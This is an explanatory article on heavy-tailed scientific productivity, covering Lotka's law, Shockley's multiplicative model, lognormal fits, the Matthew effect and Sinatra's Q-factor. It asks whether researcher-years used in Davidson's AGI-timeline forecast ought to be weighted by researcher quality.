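# Heavy-tailed scientific productivity and the quality-weighting of researcher-years

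## What is a researcher-year, and why might some count for more than others?

A researcher-year is a unit of scientific effort equal to one year of work by one researcher. A laboratory of twenty researchers that runs for five years puts in a hundred researcher-years. Every researcher's year counts the same, whether they are a Nobel laureate or a first-year postdoc. But a small share of scientists accounts for a large share of papers, citations and discoveries, which is a reason to suspect that a plain count of researcher-years measures the wrong thing.

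The suspicion matters most when someone bases a forecast on the count of researcher-years. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) tried to forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. One of his methods starts from the researcher-years spent on AI since 1956. He wrote that the growth rate he needed should "ideally" control for the researchers' quality, but that none of his data sources reported such a figure.

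### The plain count

Statistical offices around the world take their definitions from the OECD's *Frascati Manual* (2015), which separates the headcount of research staff, in which each person counts as one, from their full-time equivalent. UNESCO's *Goal 9*, the technical note to a United Nations indicator of research staffing, quotes the manual's wording, which defines researchers as "professionals engaged in the conception or creation of new knowledge". The full-time equivalent is the number of hours someone actually spends on research and development in a period, divided by the hours people conventionally work in it. A professor who teaches for half the week and does research for the other half counts as one in the headcount and as half a full-time equivalent. Strictly, a researcher-year is one full-time equivalent kept up for a year.

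Even the official figures rely a good deal on estimates. UNESCO notes that many developing countries survey their research staff irregularly because surveys are expensive, that some national surveys leave out business, and that its statisticians sometimes estimate a missing full-time figure from a headcount.

Cumulative effort is the running total of researcher-years since some starting date. A field that employs 100 researchers for ten years and then 200 for five has a cumulative effort of 2,000 researcher-years, half of it from the last third of its history.

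### Why forecasters count effort

Davidson defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. He wanted to see how much one could say about when AGI will arrive without judging how close existing systems had come. So he imagined someone who goes into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which is usually considered the start of the field. Once a year this person learns how much effort and computing power has gone into AI research, and whether AGI exists yet. Davidson asked what probability this person could reasonably give to AGI arriving by some later date.

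They could simply count calendar years. But then 1960 weighs as much as 2020, although far more people worked on AI in 2020. Counting researcher-years removes that oddity, and it has some economics behind it. Davidson borrows a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

$$\dot A=\delta L_A A^{\phi}$$

$A$ is the level of AI technology, $\dot A$ is the rate at which it rises, $L_A$ is the number of AI researchers at the time, and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\phi$ determines whether earlier progress makes later research easier (above zero) or harder (below zero). For a given level of technology, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. Because $L_A$ is a headcount, every researcher counts equally.

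Davidson derives from this his rule that each 1% rise in cumulative researcher-years is one more "trial", or chance of success. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), states the assumption behind this rule, which is that every 1% rise in the level of AI technology has the same chance of producing AGI. Switching from calendar years to researcher-years raised Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from about 4% to 8%, because AI research was growing faster than research in general.

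The growth rate therefore matters a lot, and the data behind it are rough. Davidson's sources gave the number of researchers at one moment, or the growth in conference attendance or published papers, and they suggested rates from 3% to 21% a year. He preferred 11.4%, the average growth of peer-reviewed AI papers over twenty years according to the 2019 edition of the AI Index, a yearly statistical survey of the field. Paper counts are a poor proxy for the number of researchers. If each researcher publishes more than before, the number of papers grows faster than the number of researchers. A count of papers also includes prolific authors many times, so in effect it already weights researchers by output, though nobody planned it that way.

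The comparison rate has a different defect. For a typical research effort, Davidson used 4.3% a year, the growth rate of American research and development since 1930 given in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). Rather than counting researchers, that paper divided research spending by the average income of university-educated men to get the "effective" number of researchers the money could buy. By this method, someone who earns half the average counts as half a researcher, and if a field hires its best people first, the later, lower-paid recruits add less. The 4.3% therefore adjusts for quality, at least to the extent that pay reflects quality, while the 11.4% Davidson compared it with includes no deliberate adjustment.

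### Weighting the years

Putting quality in explicitly takes one extra symbol. Give each researcher $i$ a weight $w_i$ for the contribution one would expect from a year of their work, multiply it by the years $t_i$ that they have worked, and add up:

$$E=\sum_i w_i\,t_i$$

The total $E$ is quality-weighted effort. If every weight is 1, $E$ is the number of researcher-years. The unit is arbitrary, so for convenience an ordinary researcher has a weight of 1.

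Weighting researcher-years is worthwhile mainly because scientific output has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are common enough that a few cases supply much of the total. Height is different, since nobody is ten times the average. Heavy-tailed distributions can have different shapes. Delabays and Tyloo (2020), in *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of the Number of Papers within Scientific Journals*, found that the number of papers an author publishes in a given journal is heavy-tailed, but that very high numbers are rarer than under a power law. The best-known power law in science is Lotka's law, under which the number of authors with *n* papers falls roughly as 1/*n*².

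If a field has ten researchers and one of them is worth ten ordinary ones, a year of its work counts as 10 researcher-years unweighted and 19 weighted, with nine from the ordinary researchers and ten from the star. If the field then doubles in size and the ten newcomers include a second such star, weighted effort also doubles, to 38. If all ten newcomers are ordinary, it rises by only 53%, to 29.

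Both versions start from exactly the same inequality, with one person supplying more than half of the effort. The difference lies entirely in who joins. The gap also behaves in a way that is easy to miss, as appears when the field keeps growing:

| Headcount | Weighted effort per year, one star in every ten researchers | Weighted effort per year, one star in the whole field |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 19 |
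| 20 | 38 | 29 |
| 100 | 190 | 109 |
| 1,000 | 1,900 | 1,009 |

If a star counts as ten ordinary researchers and one researcher in ten is a star, weighted effort is always 1.9 times the headcount. If the field has only one star, weighted effort grows much more slowly than headcount at first, then almost as fast. When headcount grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, weighted effort grows 9.3-fold, because the star is by then a small part of the total. The lag would persist if ordinary recruits also got weaker, or if they counted for almost nothing from the start.

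### Ability, output and the value of the problem

The weight of ten is invented. Before anyone can replace it with an estimate, they have to decide what it should measure, and people use the word "quality" for at least three things about a researcher. The first is ability, meaning what the person would achieve with the same time, money and colleagues as everybody else. The second is output, meaning the papers, citations and discoveries that resulted from the person's work. The third is the value of the problem the person works on, which depends on what one wants solved.

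Output is by far the easiest thing to count, but weights based on it can mislead. *Heavy-tailed probability distributions in social sciences* (2023) shows that chance alone can generate a heavy-tailed distribution of citations, and concludes that citation counts and journal impact factors cannot indicate a published work's scientific quality. That conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. Chance could produce the pattern, but that doesn't show that it did, and a citation count that is partly luck may still carry some information about quality.

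Unequal scientific output justifies unequal weights for researcher-years only if some of the inequality comes from lasting differences between researchers or between the problems they work on. If output were a lottery in which every scientist had the same chance, a few would still end up with far more papers and citations than the rest. But a year of any scientist's work would have had the same expected contribution beforehand, so a simple headcount would be the right measure.

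*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) estimates researchers' productivity, rather than just their output, and finds roughly tenfold differences between them. The estimates follow a power law among the top 20% and the top 1% of researchers. The only close parallel it cites is a 1968 experiment in which Sackman, Erikson and Grant found that some software engineers were up to ten times as fast at coding tasks as others. These findings make a weight of ten seem more plausible, though they measure gaps between more and less productive people, not between a star and a typical colleague.

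The problem a researcher works on may matter more or less than their ability and output suggest. A very able researcher may spend ten years publishing prolifically on a branch of AI that turns out to have no bearing on AGI, while a middling one happens to work on something AGI needs. A forecast of AGI should give the second researcher's years more weight, but while the work is going on, nobody can say with much confidence which problems AGI needs. The weight in the formula represents expected contribution, so it has to depend on ability and the problem, with past output as imperfect evidence about both.

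### Growth or only level

Whatever the weights measure, their effect on growth depends on how the average weight changes as a field gets bigger. The weighting exponent, *b*, describes this change: quality-weighted effort grows as headcount to the power *b*. If *b* is 1, the average weight stays constant and weighted effort grows as fast as headcount. If *b* is 0.5, a tenfold rise in headcount raises weighted effort by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of 10), and a field that adds 10% to its headcount each year adds about 4.9% to its weighted effort. The exponent can also exceed 1, for instance if a field becomes fashionable and attracts abler people than it began with.

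In the toy field, the doubling without a second star corresponds to a *b* of about 0.61, but over the last tenfold rise in the table *b* is back to 0.97. A lasting *b* of 0.5 is therefore a strong claim. It means that the average researcher's weight falls to a tenth of its original value when the field has grown a hundredfold, and to about 3% when it has grown a thousandfold.

*b* is easily confused with another exponent, which economists write as λ. Bloom and colleagues use λ for what the growth literature calls "stepping on toes". Doubling the number of researchers may less than double the supply of new ideas, because people duplicate one another's work. If twenty equally gifted researchers all chase the same result, λ is low, but their average quality is unaffected and *b* is 1. Anyone who corrects for both has to avoid counting the same loss twice. Partly for this reason, Bloom and colleagues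 set λ at 1 in their main results, reasoning that their wage-based measure already allows for a field running short of talent.

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring the returns to research, objects that neither their paper nor its data contains any evidence for that value of λ, so readers need independent reasons to accept it. The same objection would apply to an assumed value of *b*. Evidence for *b* has to come from how the mix of researchers changes as fields grow, because growth in headcount provides none.

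Davidson's forecast depends on the growth of research effort, not its level. His trials are proportional rises, and a doubling of cumulative effort consists of about 70 successive rises of 1% whether the total starts at a thousand researcher-years or at a million. Multiplying every year's effort since 1956 by 1.9, or by 1,000, therefore leaves the number of trials the same. Even very unequal productivity would not affect the forecast if each generation of recruits brought the same mix of talent as the one before. We therefore need to establish whether the mix changed as the field expanded. If it did, quality weights would alter the growth of effort as well as its level, and the forecast would change.

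## How unequally is scientific output distributed?

For a century, researchers have repeatedly found that a small minority of scientists writes a large share of scientific papers. The size of that share depends on which scientists they include and how they count. In most of the counts below, the most productive 10% of researchers account for between 30% and 55% of the papers, and the most productive 1% for between 6% and 16%.

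### Lotka's inverse-square law

The best-known count, and one of the oldest, is in Lotka (1926), *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*. Lotka counted the entries against each name in the 1907–1916 index of *Chemical Abstracts*, which listed practically all current work in chemistry. He covered only names beginning with A or B and left out firms, which gave him 6,891 authors. He also counted the entries for all 1,325 names in the index of a short book by Auerbach, whose tables listed outstanding contributions to physics up to 1900. Because Auerbach had picked the contributions for their importance, Lotka thought that this count took some account of quality.

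Lotka plotted the number of authors against the number of papers, both on logarithmic scales. In each case the points lay close to a straight line with a slope of about two. If $a_1$ authors have one paper, then the number with $n$ papers is roughly

$$a_n=\frac{a_1}{n^2}$$

Lotka fitted exponents of 2.02 for the physicists and 1.89 for the chemists. With an exponent of 2, the terms 1/*n*² add up to π²/6, so authors with a single paper should make up 6/π² of the total, or 61%. He found 59% among the physicists and 58% among the chemists.

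For every 100 authors with one paper, the law gives these numbers:

| Papers per author | Authors | Papers by these authors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 11 | 33 |
| 4 | 6 | 25 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 6 to 10 | 9 | 65 |
| Total | 155 | 293 |

As output per author rises, the number of authors falls much faster than the total number of papers they write. Extending the table from ten papers per author to 100 adds fewer than nine authors but 226 papers. Extending it again to 1,000 adds less than one author and another 230 papers. The average rises from 1.9 papers per author to 3.2 and then to 4.6, and it would keep rising if the table were extended further. Under this law, the total depends heavily on the few most productive authors.

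Lotka fitted his line to only the first 30 points for the chemists and the first 17 for the physicists, because beyond those points there were so few authors that the counts fluctuated. This is a reasonable way to fit a line, but it excludes the 71 chemists with more than 30 entries each, who were 1% of the authors and had 17% of the entries.

The inverse-square law overestimates the number of highly productive authors in Lotka's table. For 6,891 authors, it predicts about 137 with more than 30 entries and about 69 with more than 60, but the table has 71 and 14. Lotka wrote the opposite in a footnote, that there were "somewhat more persons of very great productivity" than the law would lead one to expect. A single extreme case, such as the chemist Abderhalden, who had 346 entries in ten years, can give that impression.

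### Later tests of the law

Researchers have since tested the law in many other fields. Coile (1977), in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, argued that some of them had misapplied it, including those who had tried it on the humanities. *Lotka's Law of Scientific Productivity Across the Research Disciplines* (2026) reviews 155 papers that tested the law on particular disciplines or topics. These papers often reported that the law held, and neither the number of studies they covered nor the number of years made a significant difference. The literature on Lotka's law does not fit the law, since only 9% of its authors had written more than one such paper, compared with the 39% the law predicts.

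These reports of success are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Nearly three-quarters of Lotka's chemists had one or two entries, so a test on similar data mostly measures the fit at the bottom of the distribution. A field could pass and still have half as many very prolific authors as the law predicts, as Lotka's chemists did. The weighting of researcher-years depends far more on the top of the distribution than on the bottom.

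The exponent isn't fixed either. Black (2004), in a dictionary entry on *Lotka's law*, says only that it is often nearly 2.

### Shockley's eight factors

Lotka thought the shape of such a distribution revealed little or nothing about its causes. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, proposed a cause. *Productivity of a Scientist* (Wang and Barabási, 2021) recounts that he was managing a research group at Bell Laboratories, wondered how much its members differed in productivity, and collected the publication records of staff at laboratories such as Los Alamos and Brookhaven. The number of papers per person followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the number followed a bell curve.

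Shockley reasoned that a scientist has to get through eight steps to publish a paper:

1. find a good problem
2. make progress on it
3. recognise a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write it up
5. write adequately
6. profit from criticism
7. submit the paper
8. make the changes that the journal asks for

A failure at any step means no paper. If $p_i$ is a scientist's chance of getting through step $i$, the rate at which they publish is proportional to the product of all eight:

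$$N\propto p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\,p_5\,p_6\,p_7\,p_8$$

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, so $N$ is approximately lognormal.

Modest advantages at each step of producing a paper multiply into a very large advantage in output. Wang and Barabási imagine a scientist who is twice as good as a colleague at making progress, knowing when to stop and submitting the result, and no better at anything else. This scientist would publish eight times as much (2 × 2 × 2). Shockley's own example, according to the blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, is someone 50% better than average at all eight steps, who would publish almost 26 times as much as average (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6). By the same arithmetic, someone two-thirds as good as average at every step would publish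 only 4% as much.

Shockley also noticed that the best-paid researchers earned at most 50% to 100% more than their peers, although some published ten times as much. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing research spending by wages. If pay varies much less than productivity, this measure captures only a small part of the differences in quality between researchers.

The model treats the eight chances as independent, but people who write well may also be good at using criticism, and any such correlation would make output more unequal. Several of the steps also depend on more than the scientist, since someone without money or equipment will make little progress on even the best problem. The eight factors therefore explain how output could become so unequal without establishing that the underlying differences are in ability.

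### Power law or lognormal?

Lognormal and power-law distributions are both heavy-tailed, and over a limited range they are hard to tell apart. Building on Shockley's argument, Montroll and Shlesinger showed in *On 1/f noise and other distributions with long tails* (1982) that a lognormal distribution with a large enough spread looks like a power law. Wang and Barabási point out that separating the two often takes a great deal of data, more than Lotka had. They reproduce a lognormal fit to 1969–2004 data on more than three million authors in INSPECT, a database of scientific and technical literature.

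Still, Lotka's counts allow a rough check of whether a power law or a lognormal fits better. A power law has the same shape at every scale, so if the top tenth of authors wrote a certain share of all papers, the top tenth of that group should have written the same share of the group's papers. The top 1%'s share of all papers is then the square of the top 10%'s share. Among Lotka's chemists, the top 10% wrote 53% of the papers. Given that share, a power law gives 28% for the top 1% and a lognormal gives 16%, and the actual figure is 16%. For the physicists, a power law gives 19% and a lognormal gives 11%, and the actual figure is 11%. The check is crude because it uses only two points on each curve, but the data behind the most famous power law in the study of science fit a lognormal better at the top.

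A much larger sample of careers supports the same conclusion. In *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026) studied 26,876 Brazilian researchers who had held a competitive national fellowship between 2001 and 2023. Each had published at least ten articles over at least ten years. A lognormal curve fitted their career totals far better than a power law, and better than the other distributions the team tried. To check the fit, the team generated 10,000 artificial samples from the curve. Nearly half strayed further from it than the real data did, so the test gave no reason to reject the lognormal.

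The curve has a median of 68 articles. The top 10% of researchers write 30% of the articles, and the top 1% write 6%. About one researcher in 900 writes at least ten times the median, which is the output of the star in the toy field, who has a weight of ten. In Shockley's model, if the eight factors are independent and equally variable, researchers need to differ by only about 30% on each (one standard deviation) to produce this much inequality.

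The rejection of the power law is less impressive than it sounds, however. Under an inverse-square law that starts at ten articles, about half of the researchers would have fewer than 20, but these were established scientists with a median of 68. The very top may still follow a power law, as *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* reported for its top 20% and top 1%. Frota and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have seen departures from the lognormal there. The lognormal seems to describe the bulk of working scientists well, but the distribution within the top fraction of a percent is unsettled.

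Under a strict inverse-square law, average output rises as a field grows, because a bigger field is more likely to include someone extraordinarily prolific. Weighting researchers by output would then give an exponent *b* slightly above 1, even though every recruit came from the same pool as before. Under a lognormal distribution, average output stays the same as the field grows, so *b* would be exactly 1.

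Lotka's scepticism about inferring the cause of inequality from the shape of the distribution seems justified. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, sort distributions of individual output into four types and assign each its own mechanism, with "proportionate differentiation" assigned to lognormal distributions. But Shockley derived a lognormal distribution from differences in ability, while Frota and colleagues interpret theirs as a sign of cumulative advantage, in which early success brings the resources and visibility for more. Both processes are multiplicative, so they can produce the same curve.

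### Citations

Paper counts measure activity, and a researcher could write many papers that nobody uses. Citations, which come somewhat closer to measuring influence, are distributed very unequally across papers. The blog post on Shockley describes the distribution as lognormal and puts the median paper at zero citations, though its author gives that figure from memory.

Citations are also unequally distributed among scientists. *Global citation inequality is on the rise* (Nielsen and Andersen, 2021) studied 26 million papers and 4 million authors. The most-cited 1% of scientists had 14% of the citations in 2000 and 21% in 2015. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has it all, rose from 0.65 to 0.70.

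The rise in leading scientists' share of citations may not mean that they are pulling away from the rest. Times Higher Education's *Elite scientists increase stranglehold on academic publishing* (2021) reported that the number of authors per paper rose at the same time. A senior scientist who puts their name to the work of a larger team collects more citations without contributing more. In Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite*, one of the two authors suggested that huge teams could be part of the explanation, but said that establishing the link would take more research.

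Wang and Barabási cite a study of more than 15 million scientists, fewer than 1% of whom published at least one paper in every year from 1996 to 2011. This group produced 41.7% of all papers and 87.1% of those with more than 1,000 citations. These shares are not comparable with those of a "top 1%" elsewhere, because scientists qualified for the group by publishing every year rather than by publishing the most papers. The shares also depend on how co-authored papers are counted. If a paper is credited to the group whenever one of its authors belongs to it, the group gets full credit for work it shared with many others.

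### Does the top stay the same?

A lasting gap between leading researchers and the rest would matter more for weighting than a gap in any one year. *Top performers and top journals* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2026) followed 144,314 Polish scientists and their 433,546 articles from 1992 to 2021, in five six-year periods. Kwiek and Roszka had found in 2024 that the top 1% of Polish scientists produced about 10% of the country's publications and the top 10% about half, and that these shares had not changed in three decades. An earlier study by Kwiek found that top performers also produced about half of all publications across 11 European countries. If the top 10% produce half the papers, the top 1% would produce 25% under a power law and 15% under a lognormal, both more than the Polish share of about 10%.

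The newer study also considers quality. In every discipline and period, papers in the most prestigious tenth of journals came overwhelmingly from the most productive tenth of scientists. So the people who publish most are not, on the whole, producing minor papers. However, this result may partly reflect how Kwiek and Roszka measure productivity. They give more credit for papers in prestigious journals, so scientists who publish in those journals will tend to rank as top performers.

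The top tenth's share of papers is stable in these figures, but the people in the top tenth may change from one period to the next, since a new ranking in each period would always produce a top tenth. We also can't tell from a stable share whether a field's average quality has changed. If every Polish scientist had become half as good, the top tenth would still have half the papers. Such data are compatible with a *b* of 1 or well below 1.

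### Why the measured shares differ

The shares below describe very different populations. The shares for Lotka come from adding up his table, and those for the Brazilian researchers come from the fitted curve.

| Study | Researchers | What is counted | Top 1% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotka | 6,891 chemists, 1907–1916 | Index entries | 16% | 53% |
| Lotka | 1,325 physicists, up to 1900 | Outstanding contributions | 11% | 44% |
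| Frota and colleagues | 26,876 Brazilian fellowship holders | Articles over a career | 6% | 30% |
| Kwiek and Roszka | Polish scientists over three decades | Publications | About 10% | About 50% |
| Nielsen and Andersen | 4 million authors | Citations | 14% in 2000, 21% in 2015 | – |

The biggest reason for the differences is probably who gets into the sample. The Brazilian study includes no one with fewer than ten articles, while most of Lotka's chemists had a single entry. Dropping the single-entry authors from his table lowers the share of the top 10% from 53% to 44%, and that of the top 1% from 16% to 12%. Lotka could also only count people who had published something. Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, reports that in a typical laboratory of the kind Shockley studied, more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years. If a third of all chemists were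 missing from Lotka's index because they had published nothing, including them would raise the share of the top 10% to 61% and that of the top 1% to 21%.

Narrow samples of journals also produce many one-time authors. Kwiek found that in six leading journals of higher education research, about 80% of authors published only one paper in twenty years and 3.3% published five or more. Under the inverse-square law the figures would be 61% and 13%. Many of the 80% presumably published much more elsewhere.

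Publication rates differ so much between fields that pooling them adds to the measured inequality. The median Brazilian fellowship holder had 126 articles in the health sciences, 60 in the exact and earth sciences, and 36 in linguistics, literature and the arts. Wang and Barabási report that the average number of publications per faculty member at American universities over five years ranged from 1.2 in history to 10.5 in chemistry. This does not mean that a chemist's work is worth nearly nine times a historian's. Journal counts are also a poor measure of output in computer science, where researchers publish mainly at conferences. The Computing Research Association called the result "nonsense" when *US News and World Report* ranked computer science departments by journal papers in 2017.

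The way co-authors are credited can change how unequal output appears. Suppose a laboratory head co-signs 20 papers, four by each of five junior researchers. If every author gets full credit, the head has half of the laboratory's total. The head's share rises to all of it if only the senior author counts, and falls to zero if only the first-named junior author counts. Lotka credited joint papers to the senior author alone, and he warned that Abderhalden had not produced his 346 entries unassisted. Frota and colleagues gave every listed author full credit, whatever they had done. Under that rule, even a laboratory technician can appear extremely productive. According to Wang and Barabási, some technicians have their names on hundreds of papers.

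Counting papers over a longer period has two opposite effects on measured inequality. It reduces the role of chance, since over a short period a scientist who is between papers looks the same as one who has stopped, but it also gives careers time to diverge. Among the Brazilian researchers, the Gini coefficient for publications rose steadily with years since the doctorate, though only by 0.019 per decade. Frota and colleagues note that the rise was steeper in samples not selected for performance.

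A more basic drawback of using a long window to weight researcher-years is that it counts career length twice. Someone who publishes three papers a year for thirty years ends up with 90, and someone who does so for ten years ends up with 30, but a year of their work is worth the same. The formula for quality-weighted effort already includes career length in $t_i$, so the weight should not depend on it too. The same problem affects many authors with one paper. Some of them probably spent two years in research, published their thesis work and left, in which case they added few researcher-years and need not have a low weight.

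The ideal data would cover everyone employed in research over the same few years, whether or not they published. Shockley's laboratory data come closest. They are also among the most unequal, with over a third of the staff publishing nothing and a very small fraction writing much of the total. Staff at Los Alamos who published nothing may still have done useful work, because the laboratory designs nuclear weapons and does not publish all its findings.

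## How much of the inequality comes from ability?

Two scientists of equal ability can end up with very different records. If one wins an early grant by luck, hires an assistant and publishes more, the longer publication list will help win the next grant. Twenty years later, that scientist will seem to have been more able from the start. A forecaster who weights researcher-years by output will therefore credit people with advantages that came from their posts, their funding or chance.

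### The Matthew effect

The best-known account of this process is the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), named after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, "unto every one that hath shall be given". His evidence came largely from Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who told her that famous scientists get too much of the credit for joint work. Merton later conceded that he had used her interviews so heavily that she should have been a co-author.

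In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton quotes the population geneticist Richard Lewontin and the biochemist John Hubby, who published two papers in the same issue of a journal and took turns as first author. The paper with Lewontin as first author was cited about 525 times, and the one with Hubby as first author about 310 times. They attributed the gap to the Matthew effect, since Lewontin was much better known to the readers. But Lewontin's paper reported the results while Hubby's described the method, and readers may have had more use for the results.

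Strictly, the Matthew effect concerns credit, and Merton called the wider process cumulative advantage. It begins when a scientist's early work stands out, through ability or chance. Recognition then brings a better post, equipment, assistants, time for research and stimulating colleagues. These let the scientist produce more, which brings more recognition and widens the gap with other scientists.

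Large inequality can arise between equally able researchers when past output raises the chance of future funding. In a simple example, two equally able researchers start with one paper each. A funder awards one grant at a time, every grant yields one paper, and each researcher's chance of winning equals their share of the papers so far. Each has a 50% chance of winning the first grant. The winner then has two of the three papers, and so a 67% chance of winning the second grant. Another win raises the chance to 75%. After many grants, every possible split of the papers is equally likely, so in half of all cases one researcher has at least three times as many papers as the other.

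With 100 equally able researchers and 10,000 grants, the average shares of the papers are as follows:

| | Everyone always has the same chance | Chance depends on papers so far |
|---|---|---|
| Top researcher | 1.3% | 5% |
| Top 10 researchers | 12% | 33% |
| Bottom 50 researchers | 46% | 15% |

The top shares in the right-hand column are close to those Frota and colleagues found among Brazilian fellowship holders, so luck with feedback can produce about as much inequality as exists among those established scientists. Yet every researcher in the example deserves a weight of 1, because the funder would still have awarded 10,000 grants and received 10,000 papers if the eventual star had never entered the field.

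Past output also predicts future output in the example, because whoever is ahead gets more of the grants. So persistent productivity over a career is weaker evidence of ability than it seems. *Once Highly Productive, Forever Highly Productive* (2022) traced full professors back through earlier stages of their careers. In several fields, including chemical engineering, no full professor had risen from the least productive class to the most productive after becoming an associate professor. Both lasting differences in ability and cumulative advantage would produce this pattern.

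Evidence that real careers diverge in this way is mixed. Allison and Stewart compared about 2,000 American scientists in a 1974 study that Merton cites, and found that older groups were more unequal than younger ones in both papers and citations. In a 1982 study, Allison, Long and Krauze followed cohorts of chemists and biochemists over time and found that inequality in papers grew with age but inequality in citations did not. Even a growing gap could mean only that abler scientists improve faster. The concentration of laureates at a few universities is also ambiguous. Among future laureates at American universities, 49% did their prize-winning research at five universities that had less than 3% of American faculty. Those universities may have made the laureates better, or may have hired scientists who were already better.

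### Separating luck from a personal factor

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tried to separate luck from lasting differences between scientists. They studied 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals over at least 20 years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between, which they call the random-impact rule. Most physicists published their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers, but the number of papers they wrote each year fully explained this timing.

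If luck were everything, all scientists would draw their papers' citations from the same distribution. In fact some physicists' papers did consistently better than others', so the team added a personal factor:

$$c_{10}=Q_i\,p$$

Here $c_{10}$ is the number of citations a paper has after ten years, and $p$ is the luck of that paper, drawn afresh each time from a distribution common to everybody. $Q_i$ belongs to scientist $i$ and stays constant. For someone with many papers, the estimate is

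$$Q_i=e^{\langle \log c_{10}\rangle-\mu_p}$$

where $\langle \log c_{10}\rangle$ is the average logarithm of the scientist's citation counts and $\mu_p$, about 0.92, is the average logarithm of luck. Suppose someone has 50 papers, ten each with 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 citations. Their *Q* is about 4. If one of the papers with 50 citations had 5,000 instead, the mean number of citations per paper would rise almost sevenfold, from 17 to 116, but *Q* would rise by only 10%. A high *Q* therefore requires many well-cited papers.

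On the logarithmic scale, luck has a variance of 0.93 and *Q* a variance of 0.21, so luck accounts for about 82% of the variation for a single paper. Over a career of 28 papers, the median in the fitted model, most of the luck averages out, and *Q* accounts for about 86% of the variation in scientists' average log citations.

The model makes several predictions:

- A scientist with a *Q* of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers before the best of them can be expected to reach 30 citations. With a *Q* of 10, the best of 100 papers should reach 250.
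- *Q* should be the same early and late in a career. Among 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, the difference between the first and second halves of their work was within the range of chance for 95%.
- Early papers should predict later impact. The team estimated *Q* from each physicist's first 20 papers and used it to forecast their *h*-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each. For 71% of physicists, the forecast for their 40th paper was within two standard deviations.

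Ranking physicists by *Q* also picked out Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations or *h*-index. The number of papers did worst.

The constancy of *Q* counts against one version of the Matthew effect. If fame attracted citations, a physicist's papers should be cited more after their greatest success, but Sinatra and colleagues found no such rise. This pattern has exceptions. According to *Scientific elite revisited* (2020), the timing of Nobel laureates' prize-winning papers does not follow it, but the rest of their important work does. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) found that it fails for tenure-line faculty but holds in the wider scientific population. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) modified the model so that the personal factor rises for a period, which would make a constant weight for each person too simple.

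### Is *Q* ability?

Sinatra and colleagues describe *Q* as a scientist's ability to make the most of a project, but concede they don't know where it comes from. It could reflect scientists' education or their current institution, and the mathematics would be the same. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) gives this uncertainty as one reason not to read *Q* as ability. It adds that social influence has weakened the link between success and quality in experimental markets for cultural products.

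The most persistent critic, the engineer M. V. Simkin, argued in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020) that *Q* has more to do with marketing than with the quality of the work. In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021), he built a model in which talent plays no role. Its scientists copy citations from other papers' reference lists, and they are more likely to copy one if its author already has many citations. Simkin simulated 1,000 scientists with 25 papers each. In over half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. The chance of this would be 0.2% if citations went to papers independently of their authors. The simulated citations also had roughly the distributions that Sinatra and colleagues had attributed to *Q* and luck.

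So a spread in *Q* doesn't require a spread in talent. But the scientists in Simkin's simulation publish all their papers at the start, so it can't explain why *Q* stays the same between the first and second halves of a real career. A fixed advantage, such as a doctorate from a famous department, might explain this stability better than a growing reputation.

Simkin also compared citations with prizes. Only 6 of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize in mathematics were among the 100,000 most-cited scientists, and Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, was not one of them. But Abel laureates were almost 30 times as likely as other mathematicians to be on the list, which included fewer than 1% of all mathematicians. Citations are a poor but still useful guide to mathematical talent. *The correlation coefficient between citation metrics and winning a Nobel or Abel Prize* (2021) therefore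 treats *Q* as the product of true talent and a factor unrelated to talent.

### Productivity for given resources

Neither paper counts nor *Q* adjusts for a researcher's resources. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* tries to remove the effect of money and time, using a survey of 4,003 research-active professors at major American institutions. The professors reported their salaries, funding and working hours, then considered four hypothetical offers from their university, each lasting five years. Two offers added guaranteed research funding, of $250,000 or $1 million. Another removed the professor's administrative duties, and the last added 20 hours of duties a month. The professors gave the lowest salary at which they would accept each offer.

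The reasoning is that researchers who can do more with extra money or time will give up more salary to get it. The median professor would give up 10 cents for a dollar of research funding and $68 to avoid an hour of administration. A model then infers each professor's productivity from these answers, using the equation

$$Y_i=\alpha_i\,B_i^{\gamma_i}\,R_i^{1-\gamma_i}$$

$Y_i$ is output, $B_i$ is funding, $R_i$ is research time, $\gamma_i$ is the importance of funding relative to time in the researcher's work, and $\alpha_i$ is productivity. A researcher with twice the $\alpha$ of another produces twice as much with the same $\gamma$, funding and research time.

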